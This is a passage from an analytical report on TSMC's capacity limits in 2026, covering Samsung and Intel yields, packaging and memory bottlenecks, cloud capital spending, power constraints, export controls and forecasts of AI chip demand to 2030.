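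Samsung's difficulty has been yield, which it does not publish. In late 2025 Korean newspapers put the yield of its 2-nanometer process at about 50% to 60%, mostly for phone chips. This sounds tolerable, but it would be a serious problem for AI chips. If defects fall at random and 55% of 100 mm² dies have none, there are about six defects per 10 cm². An 800 mm² die would then have a chance of being perfect of:

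e^(−0.6 × 8) = e^(−4.8) ≈ 0.8%

In the earlier example for TSMC, with one defect per 10 cm², the chance was 45%. The comparison makes Samsung look worse than it is, because phone chips also fail when they are too slow or use too much power, and designers of large dies include spare circuits. Samsung's yield has probably also improved in the past year. But a process that works well enough for phones can be far from ready for the largest AI processors.

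Intel has been making chips in volume on its 18A process, which competes with N2, since late 2025, mainly for its own PC processors. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, said in October 2025 that yields were good enough to supply those products but not to earn a proper margin on them. He expected yields to be normal for the industry in 2027. For outside customers, Intel is relying more on its next process, 14A. In January 2026 it said it expected those customers to start making firm decisions in the second half of the year. The preliminary deal with Apple that Beebom reported would be an important first step, but it will not produce chips in quantity for some time.

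Intel is also one of TSMC's ten largest customers, since TSMC makes parts of its processors. Wei told shareholders he wanted to earn money from Intel while protecting TSMC's trade secrets. Those secrets were already a concern because TSMC had sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who joined Intel in 2025.

Neither company could do much for customers in 2026, because moving a chip to another foundry takes years. Wei estimates about five years, which suits his argument, and a determined customer could probably do it faster. But even if the move took three years, a customer that decided to switch in mid-2026 wouldn't benefit until 2029, and TSMC's own new fabs should be producing by then.

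### Terafab

Nikkei Asia described Elon Musk's Terafab as a plan for a plant making a million wafers a month. In June Wei wished the project "good luck" and said it would take "quite long" to materialise.

The size of the plan explains his tone. TSMC's fabs can process about 1.4 million wafers a month, most of them on older nodes. If each Terafab wafer needed 20 passes through an EUV machine, as assumed earlier for N3, the plant would need about 275 machines. ASML can make about 260 from 2026 through 2028, based on Morningstar's estimates and ASML's own figure for 2026. Terafab would need fewer machines if it also made memory, which requires fewer EUV layers. Even so, Musk could not equip a plant of that size this decade without taking most of the machines that other chipmakers are waiting for.

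In October, Wei told analysts that TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity. He said several forms of cooperation were possible, but TSMC would have to run the plant. He added that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited supply chain sources who saw the call as TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly.

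Wei had doubted that Musk could learn to make leading-edge chips from scratch. A plant run by TSMC would avoid that problem, so the partnership would be less of a reversal than it seems. Musk would get an experienced operator, and TSMC might get a fab that someone else had helped pay for. But TSMC already has enough money, and the partnership would use machines and experienced engineers, which it is short of.

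It would not bring chips soon either. If construction started in January 2027, production would begin in 2029 at the earliest and reach full output between 2030 and 2032, based on Wei's figures. There was still no firm agreement in December.

### Packaging

Rivals can help soonest with packaging, because a customer can keep its TSMC processor and have another company package it. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He said the gap there was bigger, apparently meaning bigger than for wafers. That would agree with the earlier calculation that a million accelerators would use a much larger share of TSMC's CoWoS target than of its N3 target.

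Analysts asked him mostly about Intel's EMIB-T. CoWoS sets all the dies on one large interposer. EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) instead buries small pieces of silicon in the substrate, only where two dies exchange data. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through those pieces, which help supply power to the memory. A wafer that yields 15 interposers for 3.5-reticle packages can yield many hundreds of bridges, so the method uses far less silicon. However, it places heavier demands on the substrate, and good substrates are scarce too.

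Wei said EMIB-T looked good "according to the newspaper" and hoped it would succeed, because TSMC could then sell more wafers. Haas Liu asked whether customers who went to Intel for packaging might later go there for wafers. Wei replied that packaging and wafer fabrication were different businesses. Otherwise, he said, ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging company, would be competing with TSMC's fabs. The comparison is weak because Intel, unlike ASE, can offer its packaging customers a leading-edge fab.

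In October an analyst asked if TSMC would help customers whose packaging supplier failed to deliver. According to 张, Wei did not answer directly, but said that getting customers' products to market came first. Customers planning to use EMIB-T in 2027 would have wanted a clearer promise, because TSMC has no spare lines for them to fall back on.

Larger packages will make the shortage harder to solve. TSMC now makes five-reticle packages in volume and is developing versions of 9 and 14 reticles. A square nine-reticle package has sides of 88 mm, so only five fit on a 300 mm wafer. A square panel with 300 mm sides would hold nine, or 80% more packages on 27% more area. This is the attraction of CoPoS, TSMC's panel method. Asked in July about progress on alternatives to CoWoS, Wei said the pilot line needed about another year to mature.

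Testing has become a constraint as well. "You cannot believe that," Wei said of the number of testers some customers' products now needed.

### Memory and other parts

High-bandwidth memory remained scarce, and its makers cannot expand faster than TSMC. Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from some key customers and expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. It planned to produce the first wafers at a new Idaho fab in mid-2027. SK Hynix planned to open its first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul, the same year, and Samsung planned to start another at Pyeongtaek in 2028. If these fabs take one to two years to ramp up, as TSMC's do, most of their output will arrive in 2028 or later.

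Until then, the memory makers can produce more HBM mainly by making less of other memory. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so moving 10% of DRAM wafers to HBM removes 10% of the ordinary supply and adds only about a third as many gigabytes of HBM. Wei said in October that expensive components were still hurting consumer products, and that TSMC was therefore planning cautiously for 2027.

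When Robert Sanders asked in July how far wafer demand exceeded supply, Wei began "Bigger than…", then stopped and said he did not want to comment on memory. In October Laura Chen of Citigroup still listed HBM among the things that might hold back AI systems, along with substrates, packaging, lasers for network equipment and electricity. She asked how TSMC would avoid making processors that nobody could use. 박's report of TSMC's reply covers data centers, power and customers' finances, but not memory.

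The memory shortage had evidently not yet forced AI companies to cut their wafer orders. TSMC's high-performance computing revenue rose by 22% in the third quarter, and customers were still asking for more chips. Some may have been storing processors until the memory arrived, but they would not store such expensive chips for long.

Some much simpler chips, including sensors, were also scarce. Wei said in July that AI data centers had used up the supply of power-management chips, which TSMC makes on processes as old as 0.18 micron, from the late 1990s. Demand for most other chips on older nodes was weak, so TSMC had little reason to expand general capacity for them. It was adding older-node capacity in Japan and Germany only for particular uses, such as image sensors and car chips.

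## How long the demand will last: the dispute from June to December 2026

A fab that TSMC starts in 2026 will reach full output between 2029 and 2031. A shortage can last for years only if AI companies keep wanting more chips for that long. On the October call, TSMC said it had seen no sign of demand slowing, according to 박. Asian chip shares fell sharply the same day. Investors were worried about higher interest rates, AI companies' ability to keep paying for data centers, and calls to slow AI development.

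Wei had sounded less certain on TSMC's July call, when he said he was "not very sure" whether demand would dip before 2029 or 2030. A dip in 2028 would come as several of the new fabs open.

### The spending behind the orders

Four companies pay for much of the AI build-out. The table shows their 2026 capital spending plans after their October results, as collected in EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

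| | 2026 plan (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 170 |
| Meta | 135–145 |
| Total | 720–740 |

The same four spent roughly $410 billion in 2025, so this is an increase of almost 80%. Some of the money has little to do with AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

TSMC receives a fairly small part of these four budgets. If high-performance computing stays at 68% of its revenue in the fourth quarter, TSMC's revenue from it will be about $116 billion in 2026. Even if the four budgets paid for all of that, TSMC would receive 16 cents of each dollar. The rest goes to buildings, power equipment, memory and the profits of chip designers such as Nvidia.

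Their plans for 2027 are less definite. Alphabet has repeated that it expects to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, according to an EconoTimes headline. Microsoft expects to spend over $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would spend more than $200 billion a year.

The companies say they are spending because customers are waiting. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rose 48% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

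AI developers have made the same complaint. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same period. She thought revenue would have grown faster with more capacity. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026.

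AI agents need far more computing than chatbots. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to finish a task, and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of its work. If the model reprocesses the whole record at every step, the total is 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000, or 820,000 tokens. A chatbot's answer may take 1,000. Developers avoid much of this repetition by storing intermediate results, but that uses memory, which is also scarce.

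### How TSMC checks its orders

In January, Wei was nervous about overbuilding because, as he told Hariharan, careless investment on this scale would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

A fall in demand could sharply reduce TSMC's gross margin. TSMC writes off its machines over about five years. If it spends a total of $137 billion in 2026 and 2027, as analysts expect, and all of it goes on machines, the yearly cost will be about $27 billion. If the new capacity then stood idle and revenue fell by a fifth from the 2026 level, with other costs unchanged, gross margin would drop from about 66% to 38%. TSMC would still cover its production costs, but its margin would be far below the 54.4% of 2023, its last bad year.

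To avoid this, TSMC checks its customers' forecasts against its own estimate of the market. The forecasts are based on product plans that chip designers share at least two to three years before production. The market estimate starts with the number of chips the world's data centers could use and pay for.

The two estimates can be compared using the earlier example, in which a million accelerators took 45,000 processor wafers and 70,000 interposer wafers. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a one-gigawatt data center holds 500,000 of them, which take 22,500 processor wafers and 35,000 interposer wafers. If customers' forecasts add up to wafers for 40 such data centers but only 30 will have electricity, the forecasts are too high.

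Wei also talks to his customers' customers, the cloud companies that buy the finished accelerators. On TSMC's January call, he said they had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and financial returns. One told him that AI had helped its social media business. He said he had also checked their finances and found them "very rich", richer than TSMC. He reported "everything, so far, so good" after looking into supplies of turbines, server racks and cooling systems.

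By October TSMC was no longer relying only on what these companies told it. Wei said the company had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centers, according to 张's transcript. He said the findings were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. 박 reports that demand still exceeded supply after TSMC accounted for power, construction and customers' finances.

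### What the checks can miss

ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), a Russian article based on a story in The Register, is less reassuring. It cites a June report that builders had started work on only half of the American data centers due to open in 2026. TSMC's positive findings may still be accurate if its teams mostly visited sites belonging to large cloud companies, which have more money and better access to power than smaller developers, but the findings would then apply to only part of the market.

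Site visits also don't show demand far enough ahead for some decisions. A building under construction in October 2026 will probably need chips in 2027 or 2028, but TSMC is already paying for fabs that will produce most of their chips after that. The only evidence of demand in those later years is what customers say they intend to buy.

Wei said the cloud companies had told him to ignore other constraints and solve the chip shortage first. They have an incentive to sound confident, because a buyer loses little if TSMC builds too many fabs and may even get cheaper chips. They could also all be wrong together, since they are competing for the same users and each is investing partly because the others are.

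TSMC also has an interest in the answer, because talk of strong demand supports its share price, makes higher prices easier to defend and encourages ASML and other suppliers to expand. But unlike an analyst, TSMC has to pay for unneeded fabs if its forecast is too high. So its spending is better evidence of what it believes than what Wei says on calls, though it could still be mistaken, as it was about 2023.

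### Are customers ordering more than they need?

Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order have a reason to order more than they need. If a chip designer needs 100 wafers and expects TSMC to fill 70% of its request, it will ask for 143. If every customer does this, demand looks 43% higher than it is. Analysts assumed in July that demand for the newest nodes was 30% to 50% above supply, so in principle overordering could account for the entire gap.

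This would stay hidden until supply improved. Once TSMC could fill every order, customers would cut their requests back to 100, and the shortage would seem to vanish within a quarter or two. Something similar happened in 2022, when companies that had built up stocks during the pandemic stopped buying.

TSMC is better able to spot stockpiling and double-counted demand than it was in 2021. Back then, its chips passed through several companies before they reached a carmaker, which made stockpiles hard to see. Accelerators go to a few buyers, who install them in very large data centers. TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so it may notice when several designers are counting on orders for the same data center.

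Duplication is harder to see further along the chain. An AI developer seeking computing capacity can negotiate with Microsoft, Google and Amazon at once, and each may count the same developer as future demand. Hood's remark shows that Microsoft has customers waiting, but not how many are also waiting elsewhere.

Some overordering is likely, since Wei himself says his customers' forecasts are too high when added together. The important question is whether TSMC discounts them enough. Customers were still raising their requests in October, as 郑 reported. That could mean demand was growing, or that customers had become more worried about being left short.

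### Suppliers that finance their buyers

Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research raised a different risk in July. Some of TSMC's direct customers were investing in the companies that use their chips, and he asked whether TSMC would do the same. Wei said it had not done so.

Some of the money that AI suppliers invest in their customers can come back to them as sales. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to their customers during the internet boom of the late 1990s and took heavy losses when those customers failed.

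In this example, Anthropic's purchases are twice as large as the two investments combined, so at least half of the money must come from elsewhere. Anthropic also gets real computing capacity, which it can sell to paying users. But supplier financing makes demand less stable, because the money comes from companies whose profits depend on the boom. If Nvidia's sales fell, it would have less to invest in its customers just when they most needed the money.

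TSMC gets paid for its wafers even if an AI developer later runs out of money, as long as Nvidia can pay. But TSMC's new orders would soon fall, because the end buyers are so concentrated. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business. Fontanelli also pointed out that TSMC depended more on its five largest customers than at any time in its history. Wei said this was "not our concern", because there were many new companies in AI. But many of those newcomers rent their computing from the same few cloud companies, so they spread the risk less widely than his answer suggests.

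### Does AI earn enough to pay for the chips?

The consulting firm Bain & Company estimated in 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing they were expected to want, and that they would fall $800 billion short.

The margin could be narrow, judging by OpenAI's figures. In each year from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI had about $10 billion in annualised revenue per gigawatt of capacity. Based on 2025 estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey, a gigawatt of AI data centers costs roughly $42 billion to build. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would take a little over four years to match the construction cost, not counting the cost of electricity, staff or research. Accelerators may be worth running for only five or six years.

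The cloud companies can make a better case that demand will last than they could a year ago. Google Cloud's revenue has more than doubled from about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That adds at least $60 billion a year, about two-thirds of Alphabet's entire capital spending in 2025. Not all of that is profit, and some of it comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. Still, revenue on this scale is hard to explain unless many businesses find the services useful.

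The companies' cash is the more immediate problem. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capital spending. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year, Chittum reports. According to EconoTimes, Meta's was also negative, and Alphabet spent more on property and equipment in the third quarter than its operations brought in. Three of the companies that Wei found "very rich" in January are now drawing on savings or borrowing to keep building.

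Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, wiping out $500 billion of market value in the worst trading day in its history. Shareholders were reacting to slower growth in search advertising as well as to AI spending. Advertising funds much of Alphabet's data center construction, so slower advertising growth leaves less money for it.

These companies can probably pay for their 2027 spending, because they are still very profitable and can borrow. It is much harder to finance growth until 2029 at roughly 55% a year, the rate TSMC expects for AI accelerators. If the four companies' capital spending grew that fast from $730 billion in 2026, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2029. Their combined revenue in 2025 was about $1.6 trillion, so they couldn't pay for that out of their present income. TSMC's forecast can still come true if chips take up a larger share of the budgets, if governments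 and other companies buy more, or if AI greatly increases the four companies' revenue.

### Data centers without power

A week after Wei's warning, Yu (2026) wrote in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* that energy had again dominated discussion of AI data centers at Computex. The main worry had shifted from whether enough electricity existed to whether it could reach data centers on time and come from clean sources around the clock.

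TSMC's own targets suggest that this is a serious objection. Packaging 125,000 wafers a month, at 15 packages a wafer and with a 5% loss, would produce about 21 million accelerators a year. At 2 kilowatts each, they would need 43 gigawatts, about as much as all of Taiwan uses on its hottest days. Each further year of production would require the same amount of additional power. The true figure is lower, because CoWoS also goes into other products and larger packages mean fewer accelerators per wafer, but it would still be a great deal of power to connect in a year.

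Wei has partly accepted the point. In January he passed on the cloud companies' assurance that they had arranged their power years earlier. By June he was listing power among the bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, according to *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain* (Chen, 2026). Hood said Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter reflected late deliveries of data center capacity from other companies, though she did not blame electricity in particular.

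A power shortage doesn't always reduce orders for new chips. A newer accelerator does more computing with the same electricity, so a company that can't get a bigger grid connection has a good reason to replace its old ones sooner. If it replaces them every three years instead of every five, it buys two-thirds more each year for the same building. This only makes sense if each generation is much more efficient than the last and the company can afford to discard working equipment.

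Chips and power can both be short, because the shortages affect different companies at different times. One cloud company may have an empty building and no accelerators, while another has accelerators in storage and no grid connection. The second is the bigger worry for TSMC, since it will stop ordering until it has somewhere to run them.

### Export controls and Chinese demand

The United States tightened its rules on chips for China twice in the months after the warning. Around the beginning of June, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, moved to stop companies from selling advanced AI chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia by saying that such sales required a licence. On 8 June two senators, one from each party, asked for stricter rules to keep TSMC and other foundries from making advanced AI chips for those subsidiaries,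 according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

New rules in November affect much older technology, the 16- and 14-nanometer nodes, which are about ten years old and used for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). A foundry can no longer judge a chip's performance from its customer's specifications, so Chinese designers have to prove that their chips comply.

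These export controls could reduce TSMC's sales without ending the AI chip shortage. China provides less than a tenth of its revenue. If customers wanted 140 leading-edge wafers for every 100 TSMC can make, and the controls removed a tenth of that demand, customers would still want 126. The 16-nanometer lines that lose Chinese customers can't simply switch to AI processors, so TSMC could have idle machines while AI chips remain in short supply.

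### When efficiency saves chips and when it doesn't

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of the recent gains in AI models' abilities had come from better algorithms. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. If developers can improve their models mainly through better algorithms, they might need fewer chips than TSMC expects.

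But training a finished model uses only a small share of the chips. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's Blackwell, one accelerator would need 10¹¹ seconds to carry out 10²⁶ operations, so about 13,000 could finish in three months. At the packaging rate above, TSMC could make that many in under six hours. Most accelerators must therefore be used for something else, mainly running models for users and testing ideas for new ones.

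For chips that serve users, the effect depends on how strongly people respond to lower costs. Suppose that better software lets each chip do *k* times as much work, the cost of a task falls to 1/*k*, and people use AI *k*ᵉ times as much. The number of chips they need then changes by this factor:

change in chips needed = *k*ᵉ / *k* = *k*ᵉ⁻¹

The exponent *e* measures how sensitive use is to cost. The table shows the result of a fourfold gain in efficiency.

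| Sensitivity (*e*) | Use of AI | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | Half as many |
| 1 | 4 times | The same number |
| 1.25 | 5.7 times | 1.4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 8 times | Twice as many |

Efficiency reduces chip demand when people already have most of what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day probably won't ask forty just because the answers are cheaper. Efficiency raises demand when lower costs make new uses worthwhile. A company that can't justify an agent at $20 a task may run it thousands of times a day at $5. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

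Recent experience fits the second case better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could build a strong model cheaply, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day. Cloud companies still increased their spending that year. In October 2026 Wei similarly argued that open models, which anyone can download and run, would increase demand for advanced chips by making AI more efficient and easier to adopt. Neither the 2025 spending nor Wei's argument guarantees that use will keep rising faster than efficiency.

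Developers can release more efficient software in a few weeks, while businesses may take months to find new uses for it, so chip orders could dip in between. TSMC has some protection from this at present. If demand is 40% above supply, it could fall by 29% before a leading-edge fab had to stand idle.

Kaplan also wrote that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to run many experiments to find a better algorithm, and most of them fail. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train its models can spend the savings on more experiments, and it has good reason to do so if most progress comes from better algorithms.

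### Forecasts to 2030

Outside forecasts vary widely. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI in 2024, projected how fast chipmakers could expand packaging and high-bandwidth memory, then estimated how many accelerators might be available for one very large training run in 2030. Its central estimate was the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100s, an accelerator from 2022, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

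Romeo Dean's compute forecast for the AI 2027 project, published in April 2025, covered a shorter period. He estimated that the world's AI computing power would grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, from 10 million to 100 million H100 equivalents, or about 2.25 times a year. He expected chip production to grow by 65% a year and the performance of each chip by 35%. On those figures, better chips would account for a little over a third of the growth in computing power, measured in doublings, and more chips for the rest.

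In a forecast from the same month, McKinsey started with demand, estimating how many gigawatts of AI data centers the world would add by 2030 under three scenarios and what they would cost. The four companies in the first table will have spent about $1.14 trillion in 2025 and 2026. The last column shows the annual rate at which their spending would have to change from 2027 to 2030 to match McKinsey's totals, assuming they account for all of the world's spending.

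| Scenario | AI capacity added (gigawatts) | Spending, 2025–2030 | Yearly change after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 78 | $3.7 trillion | −5% |
| Middle | 125 | $5.2 trillion | +14% |
| High | 205 | $7.9 trillion | +37% |

The comparison is rough because it counts some spending that isn't for AI and leaves out Oracle, Chinese companies and many others. McKinsey also made its estimates before the 2026 budgets were known, and may well have set them too low. But even in its high scenario, spending grows more slowly than the 55% a year that TSMC expects for its AI accelerator revenue. In the low scenario, spending peaks in 2026, and the fabs that TSMC plans to open in 2028 would start production in a shrinking market.
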